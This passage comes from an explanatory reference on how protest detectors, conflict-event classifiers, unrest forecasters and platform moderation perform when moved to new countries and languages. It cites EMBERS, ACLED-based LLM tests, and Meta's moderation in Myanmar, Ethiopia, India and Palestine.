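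Researchers can misread local terms too. Büyüköz and colleagues print an Indian article about a protest and say that it uses "Goonda Act" as a name for a protest activity. The Goonda Act is a law, and the protesters in the article are demanding that the police bring cases under it. To prevent such mistakes, the team behind the 2020 corpus had an expert on each country's politics instruct the annotators before they started.

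Some errors on foreign news come from the length of the article rather than the country. DistilBERT missed a protest in one Chinese article because it read only the first 256 tokens (words or parts of words) and the word "protest" came later. Splitting long articles into parts and checking each part raised BERT's macro-F1 by two to three points.

A different definition of protest can also lower the score. ACE, an older collection of labelled events, counts an event as a demonstration only if a crowd gathers in public. The 2020 corpus also includes hunger strikes, boycotts and online petitions. A model trained on ACE had an F1 of 0.48 when finding triggers in the 2020 corpus, compared with 0.72 for a model trained on that corpus. The definition can't explain the whole gap, because the ACE model scored only 0.54 on ACE's own data.

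The organisers later added more languages. In the 2021 shared task of the CASE workshops, teams received training and test articles in English, Spanish and Portuguese, but only test articles in Hindi, so systems had to label the Hindi articles using zero-shot transfer or translation. In ProtestNews, by contrast, the country changed and the language stayed the same. For a detector trained on Indian newspapers in English, moving to Hindi newspapers mainly changes the language, because the training articles already include examples of Indian parties, places and kinds of protest.

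### Violence in Nigeria and Cameroon

Telling kinds of violence apart is harder than recognising a protest. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) had language models sort events from Nigeria and Cameroon into ACLED's six categories: battles, violence against civilians, explosions, protests, riots and strategic developments. They used 1,000 events per country from 2020 to 2024, half involving state forces and half other groups.

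They tested four general models with three to seven billion parameters, which they chose because small models are cheap and fast to run. They also trained two models of their own on 81,104 African events from ACLED. The table gives accuracy against ACLED's labels.

| Model | Nigeria | Cameroon |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 65% | 62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79% | 69% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 76% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 79% | 70% |
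| AfroConfliBERT (adapted) | 97% | 94% |
| AfroConfliLLAMA (adapted) | 97% | 96% |

The adapted models' scores don't show how well the models would transfer to a new country. Their training data came from the same database as the test events, and Muki and Owolabi don't say whether they removed the test events from the training data. If they didn't, the models may have memorised some of the answers. Even without overlap, the models had learned from summaries written in the same style and labelled under the same rules as the test events.

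The task was also easier for every model because the inputs were ACLED's own short summaries, not news articles. Somebody had already found each event, decided what happened and left out everything else. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) also uses summaries, for 100 events of political violence in Pakistan, because the original newspaper articles were unavailable. Accuracy on raw local news would probably be lower.

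The prompt made the task harder than necessary by listing the six categories without defining them. In one event from Cameroon, militants looted two houses, and all four general models labelled this violence against civilians. ACLED classed it as a strategic development, a category that also includes arrests and curfews. Someone who hadn't read ACLED's rules could easily make the same choice as the models. This confusion was especially common in Cameroon, so part of the gap between the two countries may come from the mix of events there rather than the models' knowledge of Cameroon.

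The gap affects how many events people must still label, even if its cause is uncertain. Muki and Owolabi also tested the models with low-confidence events set aside for people. In Nigeria, Llama could label 84% of the events with 89% accuracy. In Cameroon, Mistral reached 81% accuracy only when 47% of the events were set aside.

### Battles that become attacks on civilians

Confusing a battle with an attack on civilians is a serious error, because the laws of war prohibit attacks on civilians but not fighting between armed groups. Gemma labelled 62 of the 339 battles in Cameroon (18%) as violence against civilians, but never labelled an attack on civilians as a battle. A monitor relying on it would have added 62 false attacks to the 362 real ones. Llama mislabelled 10% of the battles in Cameroon as violence against civilians. Both models made this error less often in Nigeria, Gemma with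 11% of battles and Llama with 6%.

Muki and Owolabi then added labelled examples to the prompt. The table shows the share of battles in Cameroon that each model still labelled as violence against civilians.

| Model | No examples | Three per category | Five per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 18.3% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama | 10.3% | 5.6% | 3.5% |
| Mistral | 4.7% | 9.4% | 10.6% |
| OLMo | 4.1% | 3.2% | 11.2% |

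Examples helped Gemma and Llama but made Mistral worse. OLMo got worse only with the longer prompt. Anyone who changes the examples for a new country would therefore have to measure the errors again. This kind of error stayed below 1% for the two adapted models without examples.

### State forces and other armed groups

Muki and Owolabi also report that all the models were less likely to label an event as violence against civilians if it involved state forces. In Nigeria the difference was 18 to 36 percentage points. They interpret this as bias in favour of the state, even in the adapted models.

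For the adapted models, this is mostly a mistake. The measure compares how often a model uses the label for each group, without checking whether the label is right. AfroConfliBERT's difference in Nigeria was 31 points, but the model made only 28 errors in 1,000 events. With 500 events in each group, 28 errors can change the difference by at most 28/500, or 5.6 points. At least 25 of the 31 points must therefore already be in ACLED's labels. The model's output can't show whether state forces really attacked civilians less often in these events or ACLED's sources under-report such attacks.

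A fairer comparison uses only the events that ACLED classed as violence against civilians and measures the share that each model recognised. In Nigeria, this share was 22.5 percentage points lower for Mistral when state forces were involved, and 12.5 points lower for OLMo. Llama showed no difference. In Cameroon, OLMo was 9 points better at recognising attacks by state forces. These biases are real but differ between models and countries, so a model checked in Nigeria still needs to be checked in Cameroon.

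### How much the wording matters

Newspapers and governments describe the same event in different terms, so Muki and Owolabi tested whether loaded phrases changed the labels. The most striking result was in Cameroon, where adding "violating human rights" changed the label in four of six cases (66.7%). With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 22% to 96%.

They tested two other phrases on about 20 events in each country, using all six models. As a control, they made neutral changes, such as replacing one weekday with another.

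| Change to the summary | Labels changed, Nigeria | Labels changed, Cameroon |
|---|---|---|
| Adding "unprovoked" | 21.1% | 16.7% |
| Adding "using excessive force" | 19.3% | 14.9% |
| Neutral change | 4.4% | 12.2% |

These phrases changed nearly as many labels in Cameroon as in Nigeria, but their effect was statistically significant only in Nigeria. Muki and Owolabi conclude from this that the models are sensitive to different words in different countries. However, the main difference is that neutral changes also altered many labels in Cameroon, which suggests that the models' predictions were less certain for Cameroonian events in general.

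Some of the label changes are also reasonable. An "unprovoked" shooting is less likely to have been part of a battle, so a careful human reader might change the label too. The models' explanations are more worrying. When a label changed, the general models mentioned the added phrase in only 8% to 18% of their explanations, so an analyst who read them would usually not learn that the newspaper's wording had changed the label.

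## Forecasting unrest in countries the model was not built for

Unlike a protest detector, a forecasting model has to find signs of a protest before it happens, and those signs can differ between countries. For example, a union might announce a march on Facebook a week ahead in a country where organisers are not imprisoned for doing so. Forecasting models are fairly good at predicting where unrest is likely, but much worse at predicting when it will start. Researchers have mostly tested them on the countries they were trained on.

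### How EMBERS produced its warnings

*'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) describes a protest forecaster funded by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. From November 2012, the system sent out about 40 warnings a day for ten Latin American countries, with no human involvement. Each warning gave a date, a city, the group that would protest, the reason and a probability.

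Latin America was a convenient place to start because its daily protests gave the models plenty to learn from, its newspapers report those protests, and many people there use social media. A country with few protests, or with a press that ignores them, lacks these advantages.

The system collected tweets, news, blogs and economic data. Software then identified the language, people and places in each text and turned words like "tomorrow" into calendar dates. Five separate models used the results. The last column of the table lists what each would need in a new country.

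| Model | What it uses | What it needs in a new country |
|---|---|---|
| Planned protest | Announcements in news, blogs, Twitter and Facebook | Phrases, date rules and place names for the local language |
| Volume-based | Counts of protest words, exchange rates, event databases | Past protests to train on, and names of local politicians and parties |
| Dynamic query expansion | Tweets that match a growing list of keywords | A few starting keywords and enough Twitter users |
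| Cascades | The spread of a topic from one Twitter user to the next | Past protests to train on and enough Twitter users |
| Baseline | Protests in the last three months | An up-to-date record of protests |

A fusion step combined the five sets of predictions. It removed duplicates and filled in missing details with the most common ones from past protests. If a model predicted an unlikely combination of city, group and reason, this step could move the warning to a nearby city whose past protests fit it better. It also held back warnings with low predicted scores. Like several of the models, it therefore relied on a record of each country's protests.

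That record came from MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation whose analysts listed the protests that newspapers reported. Every month MITRE matched the warnings with the list, using each warning and each protest at most once. A warning could match a protest in the same country if their dates were within seven days of each other and the warning arrived before the newspaper report. A stricter version also required their locations to be within 300 km of each other. Each match earned up to four points, one each for the date, place, reason and group.

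These rules made it easy to score a match. A warning only had to come before the newspaper report of a protest, so one sent the day after the protest could still count as a forecast. In a country with several protests a week, almost any warning would also match a protest under the looser rules. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore compared EMBERS with a simple model that assumed protests would continue at the rate of the last three months. EMBERS scored about 0.4 points higher per match under the looser rules and 1.0 higher under the stricter ones. In months without unusual unrest, the simple model did about as well as EMBERS.

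In one month reported in detail, EMBERS had a precision of 0.69, a recall of 0.82 and an average lead time of 8.9 days. The balance between precision and recall varied greatly by country. In Brazil it caught every protest, but only 45% of its warnings were correct, while in Colombia 94% of its warnings were correct, but it caught only 59% of protests. *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reports that overall precision had reached 0.87 and recall 0.79 by the end of the third year, against IARPA's target of 0.80 for both.

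### Protests that somebody announces

The planned-protest model is the easiest of the five to move to another country because it has no separate training phase. As Muthiah, Huang and colleagues (2016) state in *Capturing Planned Protests from Open Source Indicators*, the model assumes that large protests are more effective than small ones, and that organisers can't gather a large crowd without publicising the time and place. They limit this claim to countries where protest is lawful. They looked for advance communication about 288 protests and found it for 225 (78%). Another 49 were spontaneous and 14 were unclear.

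Suppose a newspaper reports on Tuesday 10 June 2014 that students are planning a big protest on Friday. The model searches each sentence for pairs of words such as "plan" and "protest", in any grammatical form and with only a few words between them. It also looks for a future date, and calculates from the day of publication that "Friday" means 13 June. If the article mentions several places, the model estimates which one the protest will be in. It then issues a warning.

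The researchers built the phrase list by translating four nouns (demonstration, march, protest and strike) into Spanish and Portuguese and combining them with verbs such as "organise" and "announce". Software found further phrases in sentences that contained one of the nouns and a future date, and an expert checked them. The final list had 112 phrases for news and blogs and 156 for tweets.

The model's results for March 2014 show how much its performance varied even within Latin America:

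| Country | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Argentina | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Venezuela | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Brazil | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Mexico | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| Paraguay | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| Ecuador | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| El Salvador | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| All ten countries | 0.73 | 0.51 |

Muthiah and colleagues attribute the weak results in small countries to those countries' smaller presence on social media. That can't be the whole explanation, because recall was also low in Mexico, one of the largest countries in the group. News and blogs contributed more to recall than Twitter and Facebook did (0.35 against 0.15 and 0.03 over all ten countries). The choice of news sources for each country may have mattered as much as its presence on social media.

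EMBERS has an obvious weakness in forecasting spontaneous protests. It missed the start of the largest protests in Brazil's recent history, which were set off by a rise in bus fares in June 2013. It did forecast their later growth, once people were using social media and the press to organise, and 68% of its warnings in that period came from the planned-protest model.

Other failures involved language. In early 2015 the developers switched to new software for recognising dates in text. It didn't support Portuguese, so they translated its Spanish rules. The translated rules missed many Portuguese dates, and EMBERS failed to forecast how large the Brazilian protests of March 2015 would become. In Mexico, Twitter users referred to a protest on 1 December 2014 with the hashtag #1Dmx, which EMBERS didn't recognise as a date. It had predicted a nationwide protest for that day, but not its size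 or the cities involved.

### The Middle East and hidden opposition

In July 2014 the developers added seven countries in the Middle East and North Africa. The system had to process Arabic, and its date software needed new rules for the Hijri (Islamic lunar) calendar. The planned-protest model also needed Arabic phrases, since it only examines texts that match a phrase on its list. Translating date rules could go wrong even from Spanish to Portuguese, so moving to a different calendar and alphabet was clearly a risk. Neither *Capturing Planned Protests from Open Source Indicators* nor *EMBERS at 4 years* reports any scores for the region, so it's unclear how well the system worked there.

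*Predicting Crowd Behavior with Big Public Data* (Kallus, 2014) offers some evidence that announcements can be useful there. The study used online news and social media in seven languages to forecast protests in 18 countries, most of them in the Middle East and North Africa. Workers checked a sample of the extracted dates and judged 90% of the Arabic ones and 93% of the English ones correct.

One of its examples is a protest in Beirut on 9 June 2013 against Hezbollah's role in the Syrian war. Twitter users were calling for it by 5 June, and an Algerian news site announced it on 8 June. Kallus found no advance coverage in the mainstream press outside the region or in any language but Arabic, so a system that read only English news would have missed it. In Egypt, the model predicted large protests around 30 June 2013 more than three weeks ahead. Egyptians were openly discussing holding demonstrations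 against President Morsi on 30 June, the anniversary of his taking office.

The signal may disappear where people can't talk as openly. The economist Timur Kuran argued that people who fear punishment hide their opinions, and that each will protest only when enough others already do. He used this to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone.

Suppose ten people all secretly oppose their government. One will protest alone. Two more will each join if they see two others protesting, and the remaining seven need to see three, four and so on up to nine. One person protests and nobody follows. But if one of the two who needed two companions becomes slightly braver and needs only one, that person joins, which is enough to bring out the next, and soon all ten are protesting. A forecasting model that uses public posts would have the same evidence in both cases, a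 single protester, until the others started to join.

A lack of announcements is therefore decent evidence in Chile that no large protest is coming, but in a dictatorship it may show only that people are afraid. More data from Chile won't correct this meaning shift.

Protest announcements can also lead to false alarms. *Kickoff to Conflict*, a study of the events that precede conflicts within countries, describes the "Day of Rage" that activists planned in Saudi Arabia for 11 March 2011. Protesters had just overthrown the governments of Tunisia and Egypt, and analysts had to decide how far those cases applied to a much richer state. Saudi Arabia saw very little unrest that spring, but a planned-protest model would probably have issued a confident warning.

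An unrest index built from local news isn't always more accurate. In *Measuring Social Unrest Using Media Reports*, Barrett, Appendino and colleagues (2020) built a monthly index for 130 countries from American, British and Canadian news, then rebuilt it from Arabic sources for six countries. The Arabic version had large spikes for Saudi Arabia and Sudan in early 2011, although both were fairly quiet. It also dated the start of Egypt's uprising to November 2010, months too early, based on only 18 articles. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the Arabic press may have covered the uprisings as one shared event. A French version, which covered Algeria, Lebanon, Mauritania, Morocco, Syria and Tunisia, agreed much better with the English one.

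*EMBERS at 4 years* suggests that forecasting systems could show dictatorships what their citizens really think, which might ease a transition to democracy. But if Kuran is right that frightened citizens hide their views, they would hide them from the software as well as from the police.

### One model per country or one for all

There are three common ways to build a forecaster for many countries. Let p be the chance of unrest in country c in a given month, and x an indicator such as food price inflation. The models then differ in which numbers belong to one country and which are common to all:

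| Design | ln(p / (1 − p)) |
|---|---|
| One model per country | a_c + b_c x |
| One pooled model | a + b x |
| Pooled model with country terms | a_c + b x |

The constant a_c describes how prone a country is to unrest in general, and b_c how strongly it reacts to the indicator. Barrett and colleagues fitted a separate model for each country. The best-known pooled effort is the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded project that published *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* in 2010.

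Country terms usually help in the countries that supplied the data, but a developer can't reuse them for a new country, because a_c can only be estimated directly from that country's own record of unrest. Suppose some training countries have a monthly risk of 20% and others have a risk of 1%. If a new country gets a constant halfway between the two on the log-odds scale, its forecast is 4.8%. That is about a quarter of the true risk if the country's risk is really 20%, and almost five times the true risk if it is 1%.

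If the constant is wrong, the model misjudges the base rate of unrest, which a short local record may be enough to correct. An error in the coefficient b_c is more serious. If rising food prices precede protests in the training countries but the new country's government subsidises bread, the model will rank the wrong months as dangerous.

One compromise is to use a term for the region. Saudi Arabia in 2011 would then have received the average of its neighbours, including Egypt and Tunisia, although its oil wealth was a good reason to treat it differently. Kallus instead sorted the 18 countries in the study into eight clusters by how their protest coverage was distributed over time. The classifier received a country's cluster but not its name. A new country could therefore be assigned to a cluster from its news history, without a fitted term of its own, provided its press covers protests in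 a comparable way.

### What a pooled AUC measures

Forecasters often report a single AUC for all countries together. This can make a model look useful when it has no idea when unrest will happen. Suppose half the countries have a 20% risk of unrest each month and the other half 1%. In 1,000 months from each half, one would expect:

| | Months with unrest | Months without unrest |
|---|---|---|
| Volatile countries | 200 | 800 |
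| Calm countries | 10 | 990 |

A model whose only input is which half a country belongs to gives every month in the volatile half the same high score and every month in the calm half the same low score. AUC is the share of pairs, each made up of one month with unrest and one without, in which the month with unrest scores higher, with ties counted as half. The month with unrest comes from a volatile country 95% of the time (200/210), and the month without comes from a calm one 55% of the time (990/1,790). The model therefore ranks 53% of the pairs correctly and 2% wrongly, and ties on the other 45%, which gives an AUC of about 0.75.

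Within any one country, its AUC is 0.5, so someone in a volatile country cannot use it to predict whether next month will be worse than this one.

In the main test, Kallus avoids this problem by counting a protest as significant only if it receives far more coverage than is usual for that country. About 6% of three-day periods qualified. They were spread fairly evenly across the countries, so the model couldn't gain much by identifying the volatile ones. The model's AUC was 0.78. In a second test, on 37 cities, Kallus used one scale of significance for all of them, and the AUC rose to 0.91. Cairo accounted for 40% of the positive test cases. As Kallus points out, knowing the city now helped to predict the outcome. More local data may also have contributed to the increase, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scale.

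Even an AUC of 0.78 for timing leaves many false alarms. At the threshold Kallus chose, the model caught 76% of significant protests and wrongly flagged 31% of the other periods. If 6% of periods have a significant protest, only about one warning in seven is correct. A rule that predicts that today's level of protest will continue caught 27%, but raised far fewer false alarms.

### Hot spots and outbreaks in Colombia and Indonesia

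In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction*, Bazzi, Blair and colleagues (2022) tested local forecasts in Indonesia and Colombia, which have unusually good data. If forecasting failed there, it would be unlikely to work in places with poorer records. According to the 2019 discussion paper, they predicted social conflict, such as ethnic, electoral and land disputes, in Indonesian subdistricts of about 22,000 people each. In Colombia, they predicted attacks and clashes between guerrillas, paramilitaries and the army in 1,023 municipalities.

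The data include more than 400 predictors for Indonesia and more than 350 for Colombia, including past violence, terrain, ethnic make-up, crop prices and rainfall. Four machine learning methods forecast each year from the years before it, and a fifth forecast is a weighted average of those four. The table shows the AUC of the weighted average, first with all the predictors and then with only those that never change in the data, such as terrain.

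| Outcome in the following year | Indonesia, all | Indonesia, unchanging only | Colombia, all | Colombia, unchanging only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one incident | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Five or more incidents | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| A sharp increase | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

The models were very good at finding hot spots, the places with five or more incidents. They also scored well on sharp increases, but predictors that never change were enough to reach an AUC of 0.84. The height of a mountain range is the same every year, so it can't help predict which year will be worse. A model using only such predictors has learned where increases tend to happen, much like the model whose only input was which half a country was in.

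The error rates confirm this. With the threshold that maximised overall accuracy, the weighted average caught only about 5% of the sharp increases in each country. With a much lower threshold, it caught 96% of the increases in Indonesia but also flagged 68% of the subdistricts that had none. Since only about 3% of subdistricts had a sharp increase in a given year, fewer than one in twenty of its warnings there would have been right.

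Bazzi and colleagues also removed the differences between places by predicting how far each place would depart from its own past average. The models explained about 1% of the variation in Indonesia and did worse than a constant guess in Colombia.

The timing of violence may be hard to predict because small accidents set it off, or because the people involved react to expectations of violence. If the army expects trouble in a town and sends soldiers, the town may stay quiet and the forecast will look wrong. Armed groups may also choose targets where nobody expects an attack. Bazzi and colleagues think that longer records and more frequent data, such as data from mobile phones, might still improve the forecasts.

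In their closest test of transfer, they trained the models on a random half of the places in a country and tested them on the other half. The AUCs were nearly the same as before, from 0.80 to 0.94. This is easier than forecasting in a new country, because both halves have the same government, armed groups and newspapers, and many of the test places probably border a training place. The training data also covered all the years, so the models could learn that a particular year was violent nationwide.

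The researchers didn't train a model on Colombia and test it on Indonesia. The result would be hard to interpret anyway, because the two models predict different kinds of violence from different predictors. But remoteness, terrain and economic structure were useful predictors in both countries, and the researchers conclude that basic hot-spot prediction is probably feasible in many others. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from only two countries.

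### The case for pooling countries

The best argument for a global model is that major unrest is rare. A country with a monthly risk of 1% will have about four months with unrest in 35 years, which is too few to learn much from. Pooling 65 such countries raises the number to about 270.

A single country's history may offer little help in forecasting unrest. Barrett and colleagues looked for the best forecast for each of 130 countries, using up to 18 months of past unrest. For major episodes, the best forecast was almost always the country's long-run average, with no adjustment for recent unrest. For the monthly index, the best forecasts explained about 3% of the variation. When the countries were combined, the chance of another major episode in the next six months rose after a first by about three percentage points in the same country and one point in its neighbours, which is too little to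 be of much use for warnings.

Pooling also allows a model to use more indicators. Redl and Hlatshwayo's model used more than 340, covering economics, politics and development, and correctly forecast the following year's unrest about two thirds of the time. High levels of existing unrest, food price inflation and mobile phone use were among the most important predictors. Existing unrest may mainly identify countries that are always volatile, whereas food prices can change within a year and could help predict when unrest will occur. A score for all countries combined doesn't measure separately how well the model identifies volatile countries and how well it predicts timing.

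Data from other countries can also include shocks that a country has not had itself. In Colombia and Indonesia, changes in weather and commodity prices added little to forecasts of the next year, but some became useful when the models were trained on all the years. Bazzi and colleagues suspect that the shorter training periods had not included similar shocks. A model for a country that has never had a collapse in coffee prices could, in principle, learn the effects of one from neighbouring countries' data, as long as people in both places react in a similar way.

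ViEWS, a conflict forecasting system at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, pools data from multiple countries to forecast deaths in armed conflict. Like ACLED's system, it doesn't forecast protests. Teams in its first prediction competition, in 2020 and 2021, had to forecast changes in the level of violence across Africa, not the level itself, so they couldn't do well just by naming places already at war.

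Researchers also continue to build models for single countries, such as the Bolivian roadblock forecaster and the one in *Forecasting Civil Unrest in South Africa Using Social Media Data* (2025). These models can use local words and knowledge, and their scores can't benefit from differences between countries. But a good score in South Africa is no evidence that the same model would work in Nigeria.

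Researchers have rarely tested pooled models on countries outside the training data. Kallus trained a model on 18 countries and tested it on later months in the same countries, which measures transfer to a new period but not to a new country. The study's data are public, so other researchers could train the model on 17 of the countries and test it on the one left out.

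## What happened when platforms moderated outside English

When social media companies opened their services to speakers of another language, they extended their moderation to a new target context, usually without measuring how well it worked there. If a platform then leaves abuse online or removes harmless posts, there are four likely causes. It may have no classifier for the language, or one that transfers badly from another language or dialect. It may have too few reviewers who can read the posts. Or its staff may understand the posts but choose the wrong policy.

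### Myanmar and Sri Lanka

From August 2017, Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, out of the country. Marzuki Darusman, who chaired the UN's fact-finding mission, said in March 2018 that social media had played a "determining role" in the crisis. The investigators were more cautious in their written report that September. They called Facebook's response slow and ineffective, but said an independent examination was still needed to establish how far posts had led to violence.

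APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, a post from an international network of digital rights groups, cites a 2018 Reuters investigation. Reuters found at least 1,000 Burmese posts on Facebook attacking the Rohingya and other Muslims. It also reported that only two of Facebook's reviewers could speak Burmese in early 2015.

Software couldn't make up for the missing reviewers. Many people in Myanmar typed in Zawgyi, a font system that stores Burmese letters under different codes from the international standard, Unicode. A classifier trained on Unicode text can't recognize the words in a Zawgyi post, even if they all appeared in its training data. Reuters also found that Facebook's translation tool turned a Burmese call to kill Muslims into "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar".

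In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said in an interview that the company's systems had detected messages inciting violence in Myanmar. Six local organisations replied in an open letter that they had found and reported the messages themselves.

Facebook then commissioned a review from BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights, and published it in November 2018. The company agreed that before 2018 it had not done enough to stop people using Facebook to incite violence. It also said it had found 63% of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar before any user reported it, up from 13% in late 2017.

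That percentage leaves out hateful posts that nobody found, so it differs from recall, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose users publish 1,000 hateful posts and the company removes 100, of which its software found 63 and users reported 37. The company can then announce 63%, although its recall is 10%.

Sri Lanka had a similar shortage of reviewers. Anti-Muslim riots there in 2018 reportedly killed three people and destroyed 232 homes. Facebook, now Meta, later hired the consultancy Article One to investigate. According to APC, Article One found "only two resource persons" reviewing content in Sinhala, the majority language. The company apologised two years after the riots.

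### Ethiopia and India

War began in Ethiopia's Tigray region in November 2020. A year later, Reuters reported that in 2020 Facebook had no hate speech classifier for Amharic or Oromo, two of the country's most widely spoken languages. The report drew on documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee. Facebook answered that it had since introduced detection for both languages and hired more people who knew the country.

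Having software and reviewers for Amharic didn't settle every case. In July 2021, a user wrote in Amharic that Tigrayan forces had killed and raped civilians in the Raya Kobo area with the help of Tigrayan residents. Facebook's Amharic software flagged the post, and two Amharic reviewers in turn judged that it broke the rules. The user appealed to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to hear such appeals and whose rulings on individual posts bind the company. Meta then restored the post. The Board sided with the reviewers and ruled that the removal had been right, because unverified accusations against an ethnic group could provoke violence during a war.

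Missing classifiers and policy choices both weakened moderation in India. Facebook researchers wrote in another of Haugen's documents that much anti-Muslim content went undetected because the company lacked classifiers for Hindi and Bengali. Facebook replied that it had added hate speech classifiers for Hindi in 2018 and Bengali in 2020. By that account, the Hindi classifier came more than a decade after Facebook opened to the public.

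According to APC, the Wall Street Journal found in 2020 that Facebook had been reluctant to apply its hate speech rules to several politicians of India's governing Bharatiya Janata Party. One of them had promoted deadly violence against Rohingya refugees. A perfect Hindi classifier would have made no difference, because Facebook staff already knew about the posts and had concluded that this politician broke the rules. But Facebook's head of public policy in India opposed a ban, warning that it would damage the company's business. Facebook replied that political concerns had not been the only factor, and banned the politician a few weeks later.

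Researchers at advocacy groups tested Meta's advertising review in 2024 by submitting 22 ads that insulted Muslims and called for violence against them. According to APC, Meta approved 14, and three more after small changes. The ads were in Hindi, Gujarati, Kannada, Bengali and English. Poor coverage of Indian languages may explain some of the approvals, but 22 ads are too few to compare five languages. The test also included no harmless ads, so it didn't measure how often Meta rejects them by mistake.

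### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

BSR's second review for Meta, published in September 2022, compares how the company moderated Arabic and Hebrew posts in May 2021, when Israel and Hamas were fighting and Palestinians complained that their posts were disappearing. BSR found that Meta had removed too much in Arabic and too little in Hebrew.

Meta had an Arabic classifier for hostile speech, but BSR thought it was probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect than for others. Meta also sent some Palestinian posts to reviewers who spoke another dialect. Meta had trained the classifier on reviewers' past decisions, so it probably reproduced their misreadings.

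Meta's policy added to the errors. Meta bans praise of organisations that the US government lists as terrorist, including Hamas, which governed Gaza. Palestinians were therefore more likely than most people to break the rule when they discussed their own government. In one case, a contractor's employee blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa, which is also the name of one of the holiest mosques in Islam, after consulting a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades.

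Meta had no classifier for hostile speech in Hebrew. When a platform has no classifier for a language, it automatically removes few posts in that language by mistake, but it also finds little of the hate speech. Building a Hebrew classifier would make detection more equal between Hebrew and Arabic, but it would not restore any wrongly removed Arabic posts, so the two languages needed different fixes.

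BSR found no intentional bias against either group, but said Meta's actions had affected them unequally. Meta agreed to carry out 10 of its 21 recommendations and parts of four more, said it would study another six, and rejected one. Meta also said it had introduced a Hebrew classifier, but in October 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was not using it on Instagram comments because it had too little data for the classifier to work well.

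The same article reported that Instagram normally hid a comment only if its software rated it at least 80% likely to be hostile. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Meta lowered this threshold to 25% for comments from the Palestinian territories. Meta described its measures during the war as temporary. In the invented example of 1,000 posts near the start of this reference, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the number of hateful posts flagged from 50 to 95, and the number of harmless ones from 10 to 200. A company can therefore treat users in two places very differently with the same classifier, just by setting different thresholds.

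### What users and moderators report

These cases became known because of riots and wars, but researchers have also studied moderation in more ordinary times. In 2024 and 2025, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy and research organisation, studied moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. It surveyed frequent social media users and interviewed content moderators and others.

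*Platform Oversight in Practice* (Chala, 2026) summarises the comparison of the four languages, all of which had persistent gaps in moderation capacity, consistency of enforcement and appeals. Companies outsourced the work and often gave moderators posts in dialects or from cultures they barely knew. A platform that reports employing Arabic moderators may therefore have a Moroccan reviewing posts from Iraq. Surveys and interviews are a good way to discover such problems, but they can't measure what share of decisions was wrong.

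The same limit applies to *Deepfakes in the Global South* (Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers held three online workshops in 2025 on AI-generated videos, images and audio, with 15 participants from Sri Lanka, 22 from India and 12 from Bangladesh. Most were professionals, such as journalists, lawyers, fact-checkers and activists. In sessions of about three hours, participants judged whether examples were real, described incidents they knew of, worked through imaginary crises and proposed remedies.

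A technologist in the Sri Lankan workshop showed the others manipulated political content in Sinhala that had stayed online for weeks despite several reports, while similar content in English had disappeared within hours. An Indian fact-checker had sent a platform forensic evidence about fake election content and received automatic replies that the evidence was insufficient. A lawyer in Bangladesh couldn't find anyone at the platforms to send a complaint to.

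The Journal of Online Trust and Safety (2026), in its *Special Issue on Digital Intersectionality and Marginalization in the Majority World*, describes the paper as documenting how deepfakes in South Asian languages stay up after being reported while English equivalents are removed. One participant's demonstration is too little evidence for that claim. Measuring the difference would require reporting many matched pairs of Sinhala and English posts and recording how long each stayed up. Even then, an outsider couldn't tell whether the platform had no Sinhala classifier, had sent the reports to someone who couldn't read the posts, or had decided that the posts broke no rule.

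### What the Oversight Board's decisions can show

The Oversight Board publishes its reasons, so researchers can count its decisions. Chala collected 147 cases from 2020 to 2025, 80 of them from the Global South, 45 from the Global North and 22 involving both. In the cases it reviewed in full, the Board was about as likely to overturn Meta's decision in English cases as in cases in other languages.

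This is weak evidence that moderation is equally good in every language. The comparison covers only 72 fully reviewed cases. Even with two equal groups, the difference in overturn rates would have to exceed 20 percentage points to be statistically significant. The Board also chooses only a tiny share of the appeals it receives, and it looks for difficult or important ones. If Meta wrongly removed one post in ten in one language and three in ten in another, the Board could still overturn the same share of the cases it picks from each.

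Chala did find a difference in procedure. English cases more often ended in a summary decision, in which Meta reverses its own decision after the Board raises the case, while other cases more often went to a full panel. But the published decisions don't state the language in 75 of the 147 cases, and Chala's main analysis counts all of these as English. Only 18 of the 93 cases in the "English" group are definitely in English.

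Chala calls this coding conservative because mixing other languages into the English group should make differences harder to see. That is true only if the language is missing equally often from both kinds of decision. If it is missing more often from summary decisions, the coding would move more of them into the English group and could itself produce the reported difference. Using the location of each case, Chala estimates that about 71% of the cases involved another language, with a possible range of 37% to 88%.

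### Official error rates

Companies have data that outside researchers lack. Meta began publishing its global "enforcement precision" in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). According to Meta's definition, quoted by Social Media Today, this is ordinary precision, the share of removals that were correct. It was above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram in that quarter. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives figures of around 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of June 2026, so about one removal in eleven on Facebook was still a mistake.

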